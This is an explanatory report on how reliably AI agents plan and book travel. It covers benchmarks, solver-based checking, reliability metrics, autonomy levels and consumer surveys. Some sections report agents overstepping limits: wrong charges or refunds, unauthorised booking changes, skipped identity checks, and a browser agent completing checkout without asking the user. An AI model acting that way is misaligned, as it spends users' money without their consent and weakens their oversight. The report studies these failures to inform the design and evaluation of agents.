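A user shouldn't take ten as a general limit, because the researchers deliberately blocked entry slots until many requests had only one workable schedule left. The New Orleans request has seven constraints, but only the shared budget ties the flights to the hotel, and none of them depends on getting from a museum to a restaurant. Adding a dinner reservation, a timed museum ticket and a steamboat cruise would make the request much more like the ones in *WorldTravel*.

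*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models struggled with both travel and shopping tasks when they had to search for information and stay within an overall limit on time or money.

### How quickly the scores go out of date

TREK's designers couldn't test any Claude model, because Claude isn't available in the region where they ran the experiments, and they list no Gemini model either. They describe 46.2% as a lower bound on what the best agents could do. GPT-5.6 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

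Newer systems have done much better on TravelPlanner, the 2024 benchmark that most of this work builds on. Its best agent at the time, based on GPT-4-Turbo, met every condition on 0.6% of requests. Bui and colleagues list a later system using Gemini 2.5 Pro at 35%, and their own system reached 52.65% in March 2026. Some of that last gain comes from training their model on 45 of the benchmark's example requests, so a general assistant without that training might do worse on the same test.

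Scores have also risen quickly on other delegated work. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, roughly twice the next best score in its results table. Freelance projects are mostly larger and more open-ended than booking a weekend away, so the 41.3% doesn't predict how the New Orleans job would go. But the rise suggests that a score from the summer of 2026 may already understate what the newest agents can do, and the latest result suggests that they still fall short of a professional on more than half of such projects.

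### From test databases to real booking sites

In TREK's invented world, prices never change, and the program calculates the whole cost of a hotel stay from a single nightly rate. The real hotel in the example adds $75 in taxes and fees. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well merchants' websites serve AI agents, describes a resort whose rate page lists a nightly price, states that it includes a mandatory charge, and doesn't mention tax. An agent that reads this page correctly still can't tell whether three nights fit the budget. It has to check the checkout page or tell the user that the total is uncertain.

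Prices may also change between the search and the purchase. If the two $260 fares rise by 5%, the New Orleans trip costs $26 more, or $1,201 in total. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) describes a travel planner that allows for this. The planner treats each cost as a range of possible prices, assumes that costs tend to rise together when demand is high, and tests the total against 2,000 simulated sets of prices. A plan with only $25 to spare would probably fail this test, even though it is within budget at today's prices.

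Real webpages are also harder for agents to read than a database. In *WorldTravel*, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 32.67% to 19.33% when it had to read entry times and prices from pictures of webpages instead of text, partly because it had to notice which slots were sold out. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of route planning, adds that travel benchmarks usually take travel times from a table, so a plan can get full marks even if the agent never worked out a route.

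Agents using booking websites also meet individual constraints more often than they complete whole tasks. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) compares several agents that operate these sites from screenshots. On Booking.com, one agent met 89.2% of the constraints but completed 50% of the tasks, and another met 55.6% without completing any. The agents usually got the location right because they fill it in early. They often missed amenities such as a pet-friendly room, which come later and depend on all the earlier steps succeeding. This is consistent with TREK's finding about unstated needs, which are also mostly amenities.

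*EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on 77 everyday tasks on live websites, using success criteria that people wrote in advance. The best of 23 agent set-ups passed 54.55% of the tasks. The stronger set-ups most often lost points for making claims that the pages they cited didn't fully support. For example, an agent booking a hotel might promise free cancellation when the page only mentions that guests can cancel.

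None of these results converts directly into a success rate for the New Orleans trip. Real sites make the trip harder in all the ways above, but it has only one destination and two purchases, while many of TREK's requests involve several cities, each with its own hotel and sightseeing. The TREK paper says that nobody has measured how well its scores predict performance in live booking.

### Letting other software find or check the plan

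Adding up prices and comparing 600 combinations is easy for ordinary software, so the main remedy is to hand those parts over to it. The language model reads the request and translates it into conditions that a program can test. For the New Orleans trip, the budget becomes

2 × (fare + bag) + 3 × (room + taxes and fees) ≤ 1,200

and the flight times become similar conditions. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, then picks the flights and the room. *Embark Now* (2026) outlines several systems of this type. One uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which can handle logical conditions and arithmetic together. Another uses mixed-integer programming, a method for finding the best option when some choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether to take a particular flight. If no combination works, the solver can establish that for the offers it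 has. By dropping one condition at a time, the agent can then find out which one to ask the user about.

The other approach leaves the planning to the language model and adds a rule-based checker. The model proposes a trip, and the checker recalculates the total, tests each condition, and returns a list of what failed. For the trip with the $220 room, the checker would report a total of $1,325, $125 over budget, and the model would look for a cheaper room.

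Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026) added such a loop to GPT-4o in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*. The share of TravelPlanner requests on which it met every condition rose from 20% to 45%. In a separate comparison, their system scored 52% with the checker and 30% without it. The size of the gain is uncertain because the plain model's score varied between 10% and 25% across their experiments. Bui and colleagues found a smaller gain. Removing the software that kept a shared record of spending and blocked duplicate bookings lowered their system's pass rate from 52.78% to 43.2%.

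The checker that Nimasha and colleagues built could accept a trip slightly over budget. It scores a plan's budget from 100 points, for coming in well under, to zero, for going more than 30% over, and accepts a plan with at least 60 points on each measure and 75 overall. That may be fine for holiday ideas, but an agent with permission to pay needs a checker that rejects any plan over budget, even by $1.

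A checker that tests only the upper limit has the opposite weakness, because it can pass a plan that costs more than it needs to. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) gives its planning model the instruction "Budget is a meaningful target, not an upper bound." The instructions forbid going over budget, but they also tell the model to reconsider if it has spent less than half. An agent with such instructions might choose a $1,190 trip over a good $550 one. It would pass every check while ignoring the New Orleans couple's stated preference for the lowest price.

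Solvers can also handle only the conditions they were built to handle. *CRAFT* points out that using a model to translate requests for a fixed solver makes the solver easier to use but doesn't widen the range of problems it can solve. If the solver has no field for lifts, the translation leaves out a wheelchair user's most important condition. A model that writes a new program for each request avoids this limit, but the program may contain mistakes.

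The translation is the weakest step in all of these systems. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) lists the difficulty of accurately extracting conditions from ordinary language among the main problems with solvers. If the model translates "under $1,200" as a limit for each traveller, the solver will accept the $1,325 trip and report that it meets every condition. The solver and the checker can't catch this error because both work from the translated list, but the user can catch it if the agent shows them that list before searching.

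## Whether a success repeats and whether the agent knows when it will fail

The pass rates in TREK and similar tests are averages over many different trips, but the New Orleans couple will book only one. An agent with an average success rate of 90% might get their trip right nine times in ten. It might also succeed every time, because a weekend with one hotel is easy for it, or fail every time, because it always reads "under $1,200" as a limit per person. The average doesn't show which is true, so someone has to give the agent the same task several times to find out.

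### Several successes in a row

The usual measure of this is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p each time, its chance of k successes is p to the power k, and a benchmark averages that figure over its tasks. At 90% on every task, five successes in a row have a chance of

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Now suppose the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 90%, but pass^5 is

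0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.66

If an agent succeeds every time on 90% of tasks and fails every time on the rest, its pass^5 is 0.90. This kind of agent is the easiest to work with, provided the user can find out which tasks it always fails.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass@5 is 0.99999. This measure suits a programmer who can test five versions of some code and keep one that works, but not someone who pays for the first trip the agent books.

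Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench (tau-bench), in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and a run succeeds if the company's database ends in the correct state. The agent works for the seller instead of the traveller, but it changes bookings and issues refunds, so its mistakes are similar. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded on 60.4% of the shop tasks on average, and its pass^4 was 0.383. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^4 would have been only 0.13, so some tasks must have been much harder for it than others.

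### Four dimensions and their formulas

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) turns the four parts of reliability described earlier into scores from 0 to 1. It draws the four parts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it means for a booking agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same request leads to the same result | Average of three scores, for outcomes, steps taken and resources used |
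| Robustness | Rewording, tool faults and changed data formats do little harm | Success rate under each disturbance ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1, then averaged |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches what happens | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Rule violations are rare and mild | 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity) |

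Overall reliability is the average of the first three. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The outcome part of consistency matters most to a user. For each task, it is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. If an agent books the New Orleans trip correctly in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.36. Three correct runs out of five score 0.04. Five out of five score 1, but so do none out of five, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, succeeded in only 20.5% of airline runs and still had an outcome consistency of 0.761, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The score is therefore only useful alongside the success rate.

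*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on an earlier draft of the study, gives lower figures for outcome consistency, from 30% to 75%. The draft's formula scored a task 0 unless all its runs had the same result, so four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. With the corrected formula, the 15 models range from 0.55 to 0.87 in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard.

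Inconsistency also occurs outside tests. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) reports that New York City's government chatbot gave different, incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question.

### How the researchers tested 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests whether general assistants can find short answers by browsing the web, reading files and calculating.

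In their protocol, the agent attempts each task five times under identical conditions. It then repeats the tasks with instructions that GPT-4o has reworded to look like real typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. Another set of runs changes the data format, so that "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM". In a further set, software disrupts 20% of tool calls with faults such as timeouts and server errors. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checks the transcript for broken rules.

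Nearly all the models coped well with the faults, but the 20% fault rate overstates how hard the test was. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. A hotel site that goes down for ten minutes would be a harder test.

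### Higher success rates, smaller gains in reliability

Over 24 months of releases, success rates rose much faster than reliability scores. Across both benchmarks, the 15 models' average success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest the airline tasks leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong. They found smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

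The scores for two OpenAI models released four months apart, in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show what changed on the airline tasks:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
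| Telling successes from failures | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Runs without a violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Outcome consistency barely changed, but the small change understates the improvement for a user. The published scores fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not five. A score of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree and 1/9 if they don't. GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 therefore means its results varied on 5 tasks, compared with 6 for GPT-5.2.

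Given the success rates, GPT-5.5 must have succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19 tasks, compared with 12 or 13 for GPT-5.2. Its pass^3 is therefore about 0.7, up from just under 0.5. Most of the gain came from tasks that GPT-5.2 always failed and GPT-5.5 always completed. The consistency formula doesn't reward that change, so the score greatly understates the improvement for someone who wants a booking made correctly three times in a row.

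Many models still did worse when the wording changed, keeping between 76% and 96% of their normal success rate averaged over both benchmarks. GPT-5.2's airline score of 0.872 implies that its success rate fell from 60.3% to about 53%. GPT-5.5 lost nothing on the airline tasks, but several models dropped sharply on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to a different search. A booking agent that searches the open web is closer to the GAIA setting than to the airline benchmark, which has a fixed set of tools.

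### How much an agent's confidence reveals

An agent's confidence can be accurate on average without helping anyone find its mistakes. An agent that books eight trips in ten correctly and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which two to reject. Identifying them requires discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures.

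The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.567 on the airline tasks, little better than guessing, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.720. A high success rate doesn't guarantee good discrimination, since Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average success rate of the 15 models, 80.0%, but an average discrimination score of only 0.54.

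Calibration has improved more widely, especially in Claude models, but most agents remained overconfident on the airline tasks. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated, and in some recent models it has worsened. An agent may therefore estimate its overall success rate well but still give no warning before a particular failure.

The predictability score combines calibration and discrimination, and also rises with the success rate. An agent that succeeded 79.5% of the time and always stated 79.5% confidence would score 0.837. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, so its task-by-task confidence ratings added very little by this measure. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, below the 0.761 it would have earned by always stating its own success rate.

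### Wrong charges and refunds

Rabanser and colleagues checked the airline agents for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes to a booking, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks, and giving in to customers who wanted exceptions to the rules. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model. Newer models broke the rules less often, but GPT-5.5 still did so in 5 of its 78 runs.

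The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-5.5's were somewhat worse, averaging 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An average over five runs is weak evidence, though. A booking agent that makes the same kind of mistake could choose a trip that fits the New Orleans budget and then exceed that budget.

### Objections to the study

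Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need a reliability score separate from their success rate, because current agents are far from perfect and, until they are perfect, it matters whether an agent fails on a fixed group of tasks or on different ones each time. They accept that a high enough success rate would make the separate score unnecessary, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time.

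The success rate an agent needs depends on the job. In their essay, the researchers say that an agent acting alone where the stakes are high would need a rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. Someone who books four trips a year might accept 99%, which means one bad booking in 25 years on average. The researchers also concede that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if its current trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they predict that each tenfold cut in failures will be as hard as the last, but they haven't measured that.

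Another objection is that 26 airline tasks are too few. The original benchmark had 50, but Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them. Princeton University's *Benchmark* lists examples, such as answer keys that required an agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy, and tasks set on dates that had already passed. Keeping those tasks would have distorted the results. In Princeton University's *Provider* comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate is 52.8% on the original airline tasks and 71.8% on the corrected set, and its predictability score rises from 0.56 to 0.78. Part of its apparent overconfidence probably came from correct answers that the key marked as wrong.

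The corrected set is still small. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a success rate of 82.1%, had only two more successful runs than GPT-5.5, so it would be a mistake to rank them on that difference. The 15-run gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is more convincing. GAIA adds 165 tasks, but they involve finding answers rather than changing bookings.

The safety scores also rely on GPT-4o's judgment, which may miss a wrong refund, and GPT-4o is older than most of the models it assessed. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to check the safety measures against human judgment. The problem doesn't affect the airline success rates, because a program compares the final database with the correct one.

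The researchers list two further limits. They used only one agent program for each benchmark, and a different program around the same model could behave differently. They also turned off random sampling where a model allowed it, so commercial agents that leave it on may be less consistent.

### Newer tests and longer tasks

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) extends pass^k by combining repeated attempts with changes to the task and tool failures. A tester can then measure, for instance, how often an agent succeeds five times in a row when the wording varies and some tool calls fail. This is closer to real use than testing each disturbance separately, since several can affect the same booking.

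τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench. In OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results for airline tasks, GPT-5.1 led with 80.0% on 20 November 2026. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many companies' models, runs the test mainly to compare the firms that host the models. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so its lead says little about what the newest models can do. It does show that a leading score on this kind of task can still mean one failure in five.

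Time horizons, another widely quoted measure, can give a much more optimistic impression. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and it may also be unreliable on shorter ones.

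Suppose the odds of success double each time a task becomes half as long. A model with an eight-hour horizon would then have odds of 8 to 1 on a one-hour booking job, or a success rate of 89%. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. The actual rate of improvement on shorter tasks may differ, and booking isn't software work. A user also can't tell from a time horizon whether the same task would succeed again, or how serious a failure would be.

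Showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row. Five in a row show much less, because an agent with a true success rate of 55% would manage that about one time in twenty. A traveller can't run 300 trial bookings, although a company can before it launches a product.

### What a user can do before the agent pays

A user can ask how confident the agent is at the checkout page, before it pays for the trip. Rabanser and colleagues asked only after the agent had finished, which for a booking would be after payment. They also asked only for a number. Asking which condition the agent is least sure it has met may help more, because the user then knows what to check.

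Suppose an agent expresses doubt about 60% of bad trips and 16% of good ones. Its discrimination score would be 0.72, the same as GPT-5.5's. Out of 100 trips, 80 of them good, it would flag 12 of the 20 bad trips and about 13 of the good ones. A user who checked those 25 carefully and approved the rest unseen would still pay for 8 bad trips among the other 75, or about 11%. The agent's doubts therefore help a user decide which trips to check closely, but they don't make it safe to approve the rest unseen.

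The user can also give the agent the same request two or three times and compare the plans. Each attempt should start in a new session so that the agent doesn't copy its earlier plan, and none should have permission to pay, since the agent could otherwise book the trip more than once. The plans can name different hotels, but they should agree on the dates, the number of travellers, the bags and what the total covers. If one plan gives the New Orleans budget as $1,200 for two people and another as $1,200 each, the user has found a misreading before spending any money.

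Repeated runs can only reveal mistakes that vary from run to run. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five and failed every time on two or three. GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six and failed every time on seven or eight. If an agent makes the same mistake each time, its plans will agree and look sound. Rewording the second request without changing the conditions may expose some of these mistakes, because the agent may misread one phrasing but not another. The user still has to check the chosen plan against the original conditions, and comparing plans can't reveal mistakes the agent makes later, when it fills in the passengers' names and pays.

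## Choosing how much autonomy to grant

How much checking falls to the user depends on where the agent has to stop. In the New Orleans job it could stop after listing some hotels, at the checkout page, or not at all. The main choices, from least to most autonomy, are:

| What the agent does | In the New Orleans job | The couple's role |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Lists flights and hotels, which the couple book themselves | Operator |
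| Prepares a basket | Fills in the booking forms and leaves the checkout pages for the couple | Collaborator or consultant |
| Buys after approval | Shows the chosen trip and pays once the couple say yes | Approver |
| Buys within limits and reports | Pays for a trip that meets the written conditions, then sends the receipts | Approver, if the agent still asks about exceptions |
| Acts unattended | Chooses, pays and later rebooks without asking | Observer |

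*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers let it operate without its user, and describes five roles the user can take. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop, but can't change what the agent is doing.

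In a booking product, it is easy to miss the difference between a consultant and an approver. The couple are consultants if the agent asks what kind of hotel they would like, and approvers if it asks for a yes or no on a hotel it has already picked, by which point most of the choosing is over.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from ability, so a very capable agent can pause before every step and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. Autonomy scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for remote-controlled undersea work.

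The approver role is too broad a category for someone giving an agent a payment card. It covers both an agent that asks before every payment and one that pays freely up to a limit and asks only about exceptions. If the agent asks every time, a bad purchase goes through only if the user also makes a mistake by approving it, whereas an agent that pays freely can make a bad purchase within the limit on its own.

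The couple could also choose a different row of the table for each part of the job. For example, they could let the agent search unattended and book the hotel within limits, but have it stop before paying for the flights.

### Where real products sit

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed 30 widely used agents on this scale as they stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly fell between operator and consultant, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents were among the most autonomous, with their users as approvers or observers. Two of the five, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, gave users no way to take part once the agent had started. Business agents were split, because people build them step by step but many then run without anyone involved, triggered by events such as a new email.

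At checkout, ChatGPT Agent, which can also operate websites, asked for approval, while Comet continued without asking. A couple who gave both products the same request and card would have had a final chance to review their trip only with ChatGPT Agent.

Users may not notice that they have moved up the autonomy scale. Staufer and colleagues point out that a single chat window can go from answering a question to acting on a website, even if the wording of the request barely changes. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that ran autonomously had none.

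The researchers based these placements on public documents and demonstrations and didn't test how the agents behaved. They also included only agents that reached at least the collaborator level, so the Index can't show how common less autonomous tools are. The Index predates Lola, Muse and dots. OpenAI's wallet requires a check on every purchase, so a dots user is an approver at the moment of payment, however freely the agent works before that.

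### When an approval is worth the trouble

A simple rule can help decide which steps need a pause. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are guesses. Let p be the chance that the agent has made an error, L the loss if the error goes through, d the chance that a review catches it, and a the cost of the user's attention. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the user also pays a. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

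p × d × L > a

Suppose the chance of error (p) is 5%, a review catches half of all errors (d), and the user's attention (a) is worth $2, or four minutes at $30 an hour. The flights and bags are non-refundable, so a mistake could lose the couple the full $590. The left side is 0.05 × 0.5 × $590 = $14.75, which is more than $2, so the agent should ask. The hotel costs almost as much, $585, but if the couple can cancel it for free, a mistake costs them perhaps $10 in time and trouble. The left side is then $0.25, so the agent should go ahead. At these values of p, d and a, the agent should ask when a mistake would lose the couple more than $80, whatever the price of the booking.

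For the flights, the value of asking changes with p and d as follows:

| Chance of error | Review catches 50% | Review catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $59.00, ask | $11.80, ask |
| 5% | $14.75, ask | $2.95, ask |
| 1% | $2.95, ask | $0.59, don't ask |
| 0.5% | $1.48, don't ask | $0.30, don't ask |

The right-hand column is easy to misread, because a review that catches almost nothing isn't worth having even when the purchase is risky. With a 20% chance of error and a 10% chance of catching it, the couple would lose $106 on average after approving the flights. If they could book the flights themselves without mistakes in an hour, worth $30, they would do better to give the agent less autonomy and do that. At p = 0.05 and d = 0.5, buying after approval costs them $16.75 in expected losses and attention, so they should delegate. At p = 0.2 and the same d, it costs $61, so they should use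 the agent only for suggestions.

The $10 loss on the hotel assumes that someone notices the mistake before free cancellation ends. After that, the loss could be the full $585. If the chance that nobody notices in time is more than about 12%, the average loss exceeds $80 and the agent should ask about the hotel too. The "buys within limits and reports" setting is therefore good for people who read the reports.

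Waiting for an answer can also cost money. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the fares rise by 5%, or $26, while the couple are in a meeting, waiting adds an average of $2.60 to the cost of asking. That isn't enough to change the decision about the flights.

An agent's doubts about a purchase affect whether asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would lose between about $24 and $164, as with a pair of non-refundable tickets for a $100 steamboat cruise. In the earlier example, an agent expressed doubt about 60% of bad trips and 16% of good ones. If 5% of purchases are bad, the chance of error is about 16% when such an agent has doubts and 2.4% when it has none. Asking about the flights is therefore worth about $7 even when the agent has no doubts, and asking about the refundable hotel is worth less than $1 even when it has them.

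In practice, the couple can review the hotel while they are approving the flights. If that takes another 20 seconds, it costs about $0.17 of their time, less than the $0.25 the review is worth. It also lets them see the all-in price of the trip before they pay for anything.

The least certain number is d. In the experiment with the New York trip, people could see every constraint and still accepted wrong answers, so 50% may be too high for a quick glance at a phone. The cost of attention, a, also varies from person to person. According to Customer Experience Dive, 44% of the travellers in an Accenture survey wanted to stay involved because they felt attached to a brand and enjoyed browsing. For someone who likes choosing hotels, a is zero or negative, and the agent should ask about everything that person enjoys deciding.

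### What people say they would allow

HUMAN Security's *Are Americans Using AI To Plan Their Summer Vacations?* (2026) surveyed more than 2,400 Americans in February 2026 about booking through AI. If they gave final approval before payment, 43% would be comfortable with an assistant booking their travel, while 44% were uncomfortable even with that step. Only 12% would be comfortable with automatic booking, even within a budget and preferences they had set. HUMAN sells software that helps websites monitor and control AI agents, so it benefits commercially when consumers worry about them.

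The companies behind the other large travel surveys have interests of their own. Accenture, which advises consumer brands on AI, surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries for *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026). Mastercard, which earns money from card payments, had The Harris Poll survey more than 15,000 people in 11 countries. Thompson (2026) describes that survey on Mastercard's website, and EMARKETER's *AI, wellness, and value poll favorably in Mastercard’s Travel Trendline report* gives the result on spending. Expedia, which wants travellers to keep booking with established brands, surveyed people in the United States, Britain and India (Amatriain, *The AI Trust Gap*). The travel marketing agency Dune7 surveyed 1,000 American flyers with the research firm Flesh & Bone, and PAX News' *Travellers ready to book travel through AI, but with guardrails* (2026) reports the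 answers.

| Source | Who paid | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAN Security | HUMAN Security | Comfortable with AI booking travel after final approval? | 43% yes |
| HUMAN Security | HUMAN Security | Comfortable with automatic booking within a budget? | 12% yes |
| Wright and colleagues | Accenture | Open to an agent choosing travel, with approval before payment? | 29.5% yes |
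| Wright and colleagues | Accenture | Open to an agent buying travel on its own? | 7.0% yes |
| EMARKETER | Mastercard | Would allow AI to spend up to $1,000 without approval? | 33% yes |
| Amatriain | Expedia | Would trust AI to buy or book anything? | 66% no |
| PAX News | Dune7 and Flesh & Bone | Interested in a tool that searches, compares, selects and books? | 71% yes |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. People can say they are "interested" without committing to anything, which probably explains the 71%. Dune7's own cofounder interpreted the result as travellers wanting AI to do the work within their rules and subject to their approval.

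The gap between 12% and 33% is harder to explain, because both questions describe spending without approval under a limit. HUMAN asked about an assistant that automatically books travel deals without asking each time, which sounds like repeated purchases nobody requested. Mastercard named a sum in its question and included countries such as China and India in its sample. Neither question matches the New Orleans case, in which the couple have asked for one particular trip and want it bought.

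In Accenture's survey, 74% of consumers said that if someone else were to buy something for them, they would trust an AI agent more than their best friend. Yet only 9% were open to an agent buying on its own, and only 7% for travel. These figures can both be right, because someone who would let neither an agent nor a friend buy their flights can still trust the agent more. In HUMAN's survey, which compared AI with a professional instead of a friend, 82% would trust a human travel agent more than an AI assistant with an important trip.

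Survey results on trust also depend on who is asked. PPC Land (2026) lists British research in which 85% of people who already planned to use AI for their holiday shopping would trust autonomous agents to pay.

People's willingness to let an agent buy unattended also depends on the purchase. Accenture found that 12.5% were open to it for recurring services such as insurance and utilities, a larger share than for travel. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that the few people comfortable with some autonomous payment mostly had in mind purchases that were routine, cheap or governed by strict preset rules.

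Some of the reluctance may have little to do with shopping. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a university-led survey in which fewer than one in ten American adults would let AI make the final decision without supervision on matters such as hiring and loans. Nobody involved was selling a booking service, but the figure is weak evidence about hotel bookings because hiring and lending are decisions about people, not purchases made for them.

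The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The drop in support when approval is removed is more believable, because each survey put both questions to the same people. Support fell by a factor of about 3.6 in HUMAN's survey and 4.2 in Accenture's. When an agent asks only about exceptions, the user is still an approver, but routine actions go ahead without approval. The drop therefore falls within the approver role, which is another reason not to treat that role as one setting.

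### What users do once they have an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, whereas surveys mostly ask people to imagine an agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750.

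Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but the reasons people interrupted only partly support it. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing context or corrections, and in another 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same mix holds for experienced users, they supplied context or corrections in roughly 3% of turns.

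Growing trust may not explain all of the rise in automatic approval, either. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and some of them may have been more trusting from the start. Others may just have taken a while to change a default they disliked.

Travellers may not behave the same way. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and restore yesterday's version. Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Still, travellers' stated reluctance could weaken with practice. In HUMAN's survey, 34% of people who travel very often would let AI book for them, and 31% of Accenture's respondents said that trying cheap, low-risk purchases first would make them more comfortable with autonomous agents. Whether that greater comfort would be justified depends on the agent's record.

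Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Nearly half were for software work, and no more than a few per cent were for e-commerce. Restaurant reservations were among the less autonomous uses. Claude made all these classifications and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is best treated as an upper limit.

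### How much autonomy an agent should have

Many safety researchers want an agent to start under close supervision and need fewer approvals as it proves reliable. People treat a new assistant the same way, and the advantage is that trust is based on evidence.

With d = 0.5 and a = $2, the couple could stop approving flights like these only if the agent got fewer than about 0.7% of them wrong. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 440 correct bookings in a row, or 110 years at four trips a year. Approval is easier to drop for a weekly grocery order. If a mistake costs $40, an error rate below 10% is enough, and 29 correct orders in a row, or about seven months of shopping, would show that with the same confidence. For flights, an individual has to rely on the agent's record with other customers, whose trips may be easier to book.

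A track record also goes out of date when the company changes the model. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools, model or surroundings changed. To find the right level, testers would first run the agent alone, then with a user who only approves, then with one who gives feedback, until it passed enough tasks. A booking company could already use this procedure. But it measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much autonomy its designers have given it, and Feng and colleagues themselves want to keep ability and autonomy separate. A pass mark also doesn't measure how serious the remaining failures are.

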